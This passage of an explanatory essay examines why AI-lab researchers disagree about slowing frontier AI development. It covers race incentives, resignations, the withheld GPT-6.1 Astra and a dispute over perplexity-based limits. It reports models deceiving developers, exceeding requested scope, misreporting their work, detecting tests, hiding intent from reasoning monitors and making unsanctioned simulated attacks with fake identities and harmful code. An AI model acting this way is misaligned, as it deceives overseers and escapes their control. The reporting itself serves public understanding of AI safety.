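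Many of the signatories ran the research they were worried about. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, so the worry was not limited to safety researchers. Of the 20 people listed first, eight worked for Anthropic, four for Google, four for OpenAI or its foundation, three for Meta and one for Thinking Machines, a smaller lab.

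The 1,171 signatures would represent about 8% of the companies' frontier AI staff if they employed 15,000 such people between them, and about 4% if they employed 30,000. Counting everyone who works for Google and Meta would bring the share below 1%.

The signatories also gave different reasons. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted to establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate, and hoped labs would start coordinating without waiting for the government. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that nobody was willing to leave unilaterally. Matthew Rahtz of Google had tested AI models for three years and was still shocked by the recent pace of progress. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories and said they did not want a pause at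 that point.

### How competition can divide words from actions

A person can help a lab move quickly while sincerely wanting every lab to slow down. Suppose two labs share a market worth 10 units, and each would lose 100 units in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 2% if both slow down, and each lab that races adds 4 percentage points. A lab that races alone wins the whole market. The table shows the expected result for one lab.

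| | The other lab slows | The other lab races |
|---|---|---|
| This lab slows | 5 − 2 = 3 | 0 − 6 = −6 |
| This lab races | 10 − 6 = 4 | 5 − 10 = −5 |

Each lab does one unit better by racing than by slowing down, whatever the other lab does. Both therefore race and expect to lose 5 units each, although each would gain 3 if they slowed down together. An engineer who accepts these numbers could consistently vote against slowing down alone and sign *Pacing the Frontier*.

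But competition only has this effect on engineers who leave out most of the harm to other people, so two engineers under the same competitive pressure can reach opposite decisions. Engineer C, from the earlier example, also counts outsiders' losses. If that raises the harm of a catastrophe from 100 to 400 units, racing adds 16 units of expected harm and brings in only 5 units of revenue, so C would slow down even if the other lab didn't. Someone might also reject the table's assumption that each racing lab adds the same risk. If the more careful lab drops out and a reckless one takes the lead, the danger could increase.

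### Pachocki's essay

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described this conflict from the inside in *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026), where he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He expected AI to play an increasing part in its own development, based partly on unpublished OpenAI results.

One of Pachocki's main concerns was that a method OpenAI relies on is becoming less effective. OpenAI avoids training its reasoning models directly on the content of the reasoning they write out, so that they have less incentive to hide bad intentions there and monitors can look for signs of trouble. Pachocki gave three reasons why this is getting harder. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating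 their own reasoning, and they can solve more problems without writing anything down.

He also argued for continuing. He thought the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly was that people would need them to defend against other dangerous AI. He said OpenAI was working towards AI that improves itself because it was the only way to stay at the frontier. However, he did not think greatly speeding up research was the right choice for the field as a whole, and he hoped for voluntary slowdowns until regulators or other bodies could enforce shared safety standards.

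Pachocki's access to unpublished results could explain some of his alarm, but not why he stayed when others with similar access left. His position gives him influence over what OpenAI does next, and presumably a financial interest in its success. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three days before the essay, and reported on the day of the essay that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for each day of human work. A sceptic could see hypocrisy in this, though it is also what one would expect from a lab that wants everyone to slow down but does not want to do it alone.

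### Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who stayed

Two days after Pachocki's essay, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had absorbed it but were racing because they believed no competitor would be as responsible.

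He complained more about the pressure on the companies than about any particular release. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but expected a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. He also thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped staff justify pushing ahead. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he did not call either company's safety work fake.

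One of Coxon's examples resembles the normalisation that Vaughan described. He said that models that can detect when someone is testing them had once seemed like science fiction but were now "just a daily fact" of the job. Researchers could get used to this for good reasons, such as having found ways to allow for it in their tests, or because nothing terrible has happened yet, which was a poor guide to the safety of the shuttle's O-rings.

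Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, whose conduct he was criticising. He was therefore unlikely to be trying to raise either company's value. Giving up money is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still have been wrong.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. He stayed at the company and, according to Common Dreams, considered the risk from current models low, so he could consistently support releasing one of them while fearing its successors. He and Coxon seem to disagree mostly about whether working at Anthropic makes a catastrophe less likely.

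Researchers elsewhere also spoke up. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, who had left the same company after seven years, was mainly concerned about the concentration of power in the labs. Jason Wolfe, who still worked at OpenAI, called the pace terrifying and said no single company or country could solve the problem.

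Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, added that his impression is that more senior employees are more concerned. This conflicts with the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which seniority made little difference, although that survey covered mostly academics. If Marks is right, senior staff may know more or feel freer to speak. Another explanation could be that Anthropic's founders were already worried about AI safety when they started the company. The pattern would be harder to explain if owning shares simply made people optimistic, since senior employees usually own the most.

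People who resign or post warnings select themselves, as signatories do. Suppose a company has 3,000 employees and 98% of them are comfortable with its decisions. If a quarter of the other 60 speak publicly, outsiders will read 15 warnings from people with inside knowledge and hear much less from the comfortable majority, who have little reason to announce that they are staying. The warnings still matter for the facts and arguments they contain, but the number of warnings doesn't show what most employees think.

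### The withheld model and the pauses

OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It ‘Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar’* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes high levels of deception and a willingness to exceed the original request without checking back. *‘More Deceptive Than Predecessor’* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it accurately reported what it had done.

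OpenAI scrapped Astra 6.1 despite commercial pressure, though such pressure may affect other decisions. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, points out that the decision came a day before OpenAI's annual event for developers, and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also doubts that OpenAI was merely seeking attention, because investors had been reacting badly to safety concerns.

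OpenAI would also have given up fairly little by holding back the release, because it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra and use the same underlying model to build later versions. An engineer in that position has less to lose by refusing a release than one whose company has nothing else to sell.

Comparing a model with its predecessor can also hide a problem, because it treats the predecessor's faults as acceptable. Britain's AI Security Institute reported on the day of the cancellation that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. For example, it created fake identities to deceive developers and added harmful code to simulated open-source projects. Three weeks earlier, Pachocki had written that the model was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both statements could be true if the tests measured different things. The model often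 seemed aware that it was in a simulation, so people can disagree about how much its behaviour there reveals.

If OpenAI had required only that GPT-6.1 Astra be no worse than its predecessor, a model with the same faults as GPT-6 Astra would have passed. NASA accepted damaged O-rings in a similar way, using the damage from one flight as the standard for judging the next.

OpenAI also paused work on models it had not released. In August, Axios reported a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. The eleven-day halt that followed the network flaw began on 20 September. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, later wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). Between the two pauses, on 28 August, OpenAI began training a model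 significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, so a pause in one kind of training is weak evidence of a company's overall pace.

There is no public record of how OpenAI's staff divided over the cancellation or the pauses, so these cases are weaker evidence about professional disagreement than Challenger. They do show that a company can refuse to go ahead under heavy competition. Jackson approved of the cancellation but thought it reckless to leave such choices to companies, whose competitors might not be so careful.

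### The dispute over perplexity

The people who want to slow AI down also disagree about how to do it. On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Labs would not pass a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to monitoring models' written reasoning. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman backed the idea of limits.

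Labs usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss. They calculate it by averaging the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token (a word or piece of a word) and reversing the sign. A loss of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, so on average the model is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 to bring further transformative abilities, though Pachocki did not know which ones.

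Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures. He considered loss an excellent research tool but objected to using it alone as the basis for a limit, because it misses what a model learns in reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would stop GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

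Kaplan also thought labs could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model. If a limit covered only pretraining, they would probably do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had evidence that flawed reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. He proposed also tracking a finished model's overall ability, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

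Davidmanheim raised the more basic problem that labs divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 140 on a passage. If one lab splits the passage into 200 tokens and the other splits it into 250, the average loss per token is 0.70 for the first model and 0.56 for the second. The second model would look much closer to a dangerous limit. Labs could avoid this by measuring loss per character on the same text.

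Pachocki and Kaplan disagree even though they hold similar jobs, both signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and both want limits. Their backgrounds do not explain the disagreement well either. Kaplan helped to discover in 2020 that loss falls predictably as models grow, so one might have expected him to favour using loss. Competition could have influenced both men, because any limit would constrain some companies more than others. But publishing loss figures also helps competitors, as Pachocki acknowledged in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Kaplan's technical objections would be just as strong coming from someone with no stake in the outcome.

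### The case against slowing down

Some people accept that AI is dangerous but oppose a slowdown because they think it would make things worse. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America could not pause because China would not, and that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. President Trump also said he wanted to keep America's lead. John Strand, who owns a computer security company, told TechRadar, in an article also called *Pacing the Frontier*, that a slowdown works only if each side believes the other will slow down too. He thought restrictions adopted by one company or country would be hard to sustain. An engineer could agree with Hubinger about the probability of extinction and still accept Strand's argument.

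The Chinese government objected to the calls for a slowdown for a different reason. Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed pacing AI but also warned that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Beijing called such talk fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", and foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests. From Beijing's point of view, a proposal to slow down together is less convincing when the person proposing it also wants China to stay behind. Guo was speaking for a government, so his statement is poor evidence of what Chinese engineers think.

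Academic researchers often questioned how the labs described the danger. In UW News' *Q&A* (2026), five University of Washington researchers discussed the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Franziska Roesner, a computer security specialist, found them somewhat alarming, but mainly because companies were building complex connected systems without standard safeguards and audits. She thought the results would not surprise security experts and that people were sensationalising them as "AI risk". She thought the labs needed better security engineering more than a theory of runaway AI.

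Noah Smith, a professor of computer science, said outsiders had heard that "the beast got out of the cage" but knew too little about the cage. How much the incidents reveal about a model depends on the tools and permissions its developers gave it, and he noted that Anthropic's own analysis supported this point. Smith's caution may partly reflect his lack of access, which lab employees could address by publishing more. But access does not guarantee better judgement, since people close to an alarming event may generalise from it too quickly.

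Ryan Calo, who teaches law and information science, was suspicious of the timing and wondered whether OpenAI wanted its systems to seem as frightening as Anthropic's, and whether Hugging Face wanted attention before Nvidia bought it. He still found the models' behaviour concerning. Chirag Shah partly agreed with critics such as Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, who say the labs use frightening predictions to distract people from harms that AI already causes. He also agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that the most capable models pose serious security threats. Calo and Shah work at the same university and were discussing the same incidents, so neither their employer nor the incidents explain their differences.

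The computer scientist Cal Newport was sceptical partly because he had heard similar warnings before. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. That prediction was wrong, which is a good reason to distrust confident dates but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because AI systems now do much more of the work of AI research than they did then.

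Executives who reject the warnings often have as much at stake as those who make them. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to the labs, dismisses as nonsense the idea that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026). In 2025 he argued that developing AI in the open makes it safer than trusting a few companies to develop it in private. A slowdown would probably hurt Nvidia's sales, but some academics with no products to sell also support his argument for openness.

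Critics have used financial interest to explain opposite positions, saying that labs exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful and also that labs play it down to avoid regulation. New York legislator Alex Bores accused technology companies of calling for restraint in public while paying lobbyists to oppose it, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts against mandatory outside audits. Comparing what a company says with what it spends money to achieve is a more useful test than the tone of an executive's essay.

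In his 2025 essay *Personal Superintelligence*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that societies advance when individuals pursue their own goals, so everyone should have access to very powerful AI instead of a few organisations using it to automate work. He accepted that it would create new safety problems. Platformer calls him a latecomer to this kind of optimism, since Altman and Amodei had already written hopeful essays after years of warning about AI. Someone who both hopes for the benefits and fears catastrophe, as they seem to, has to decide how much risk of catastrophe to accept for the benefits.

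Two chief scientists at Meta disagreed about the danger itself. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025, dismissed fears of extinction while he worked there. He argued that language models lack the memory, planning and understanding of the physical world that real intelligence requires, and that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI division, signed *Pacing the Frontier* and wrote that labs were very close to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. LeCun had doubted for years that language models could lead to human-level AI, while Zhao had helped to build some of the most successful ones at OpenAI before joining Meta. They had the same employer and almost the same job title, so their research histories may better explain the disagreement.
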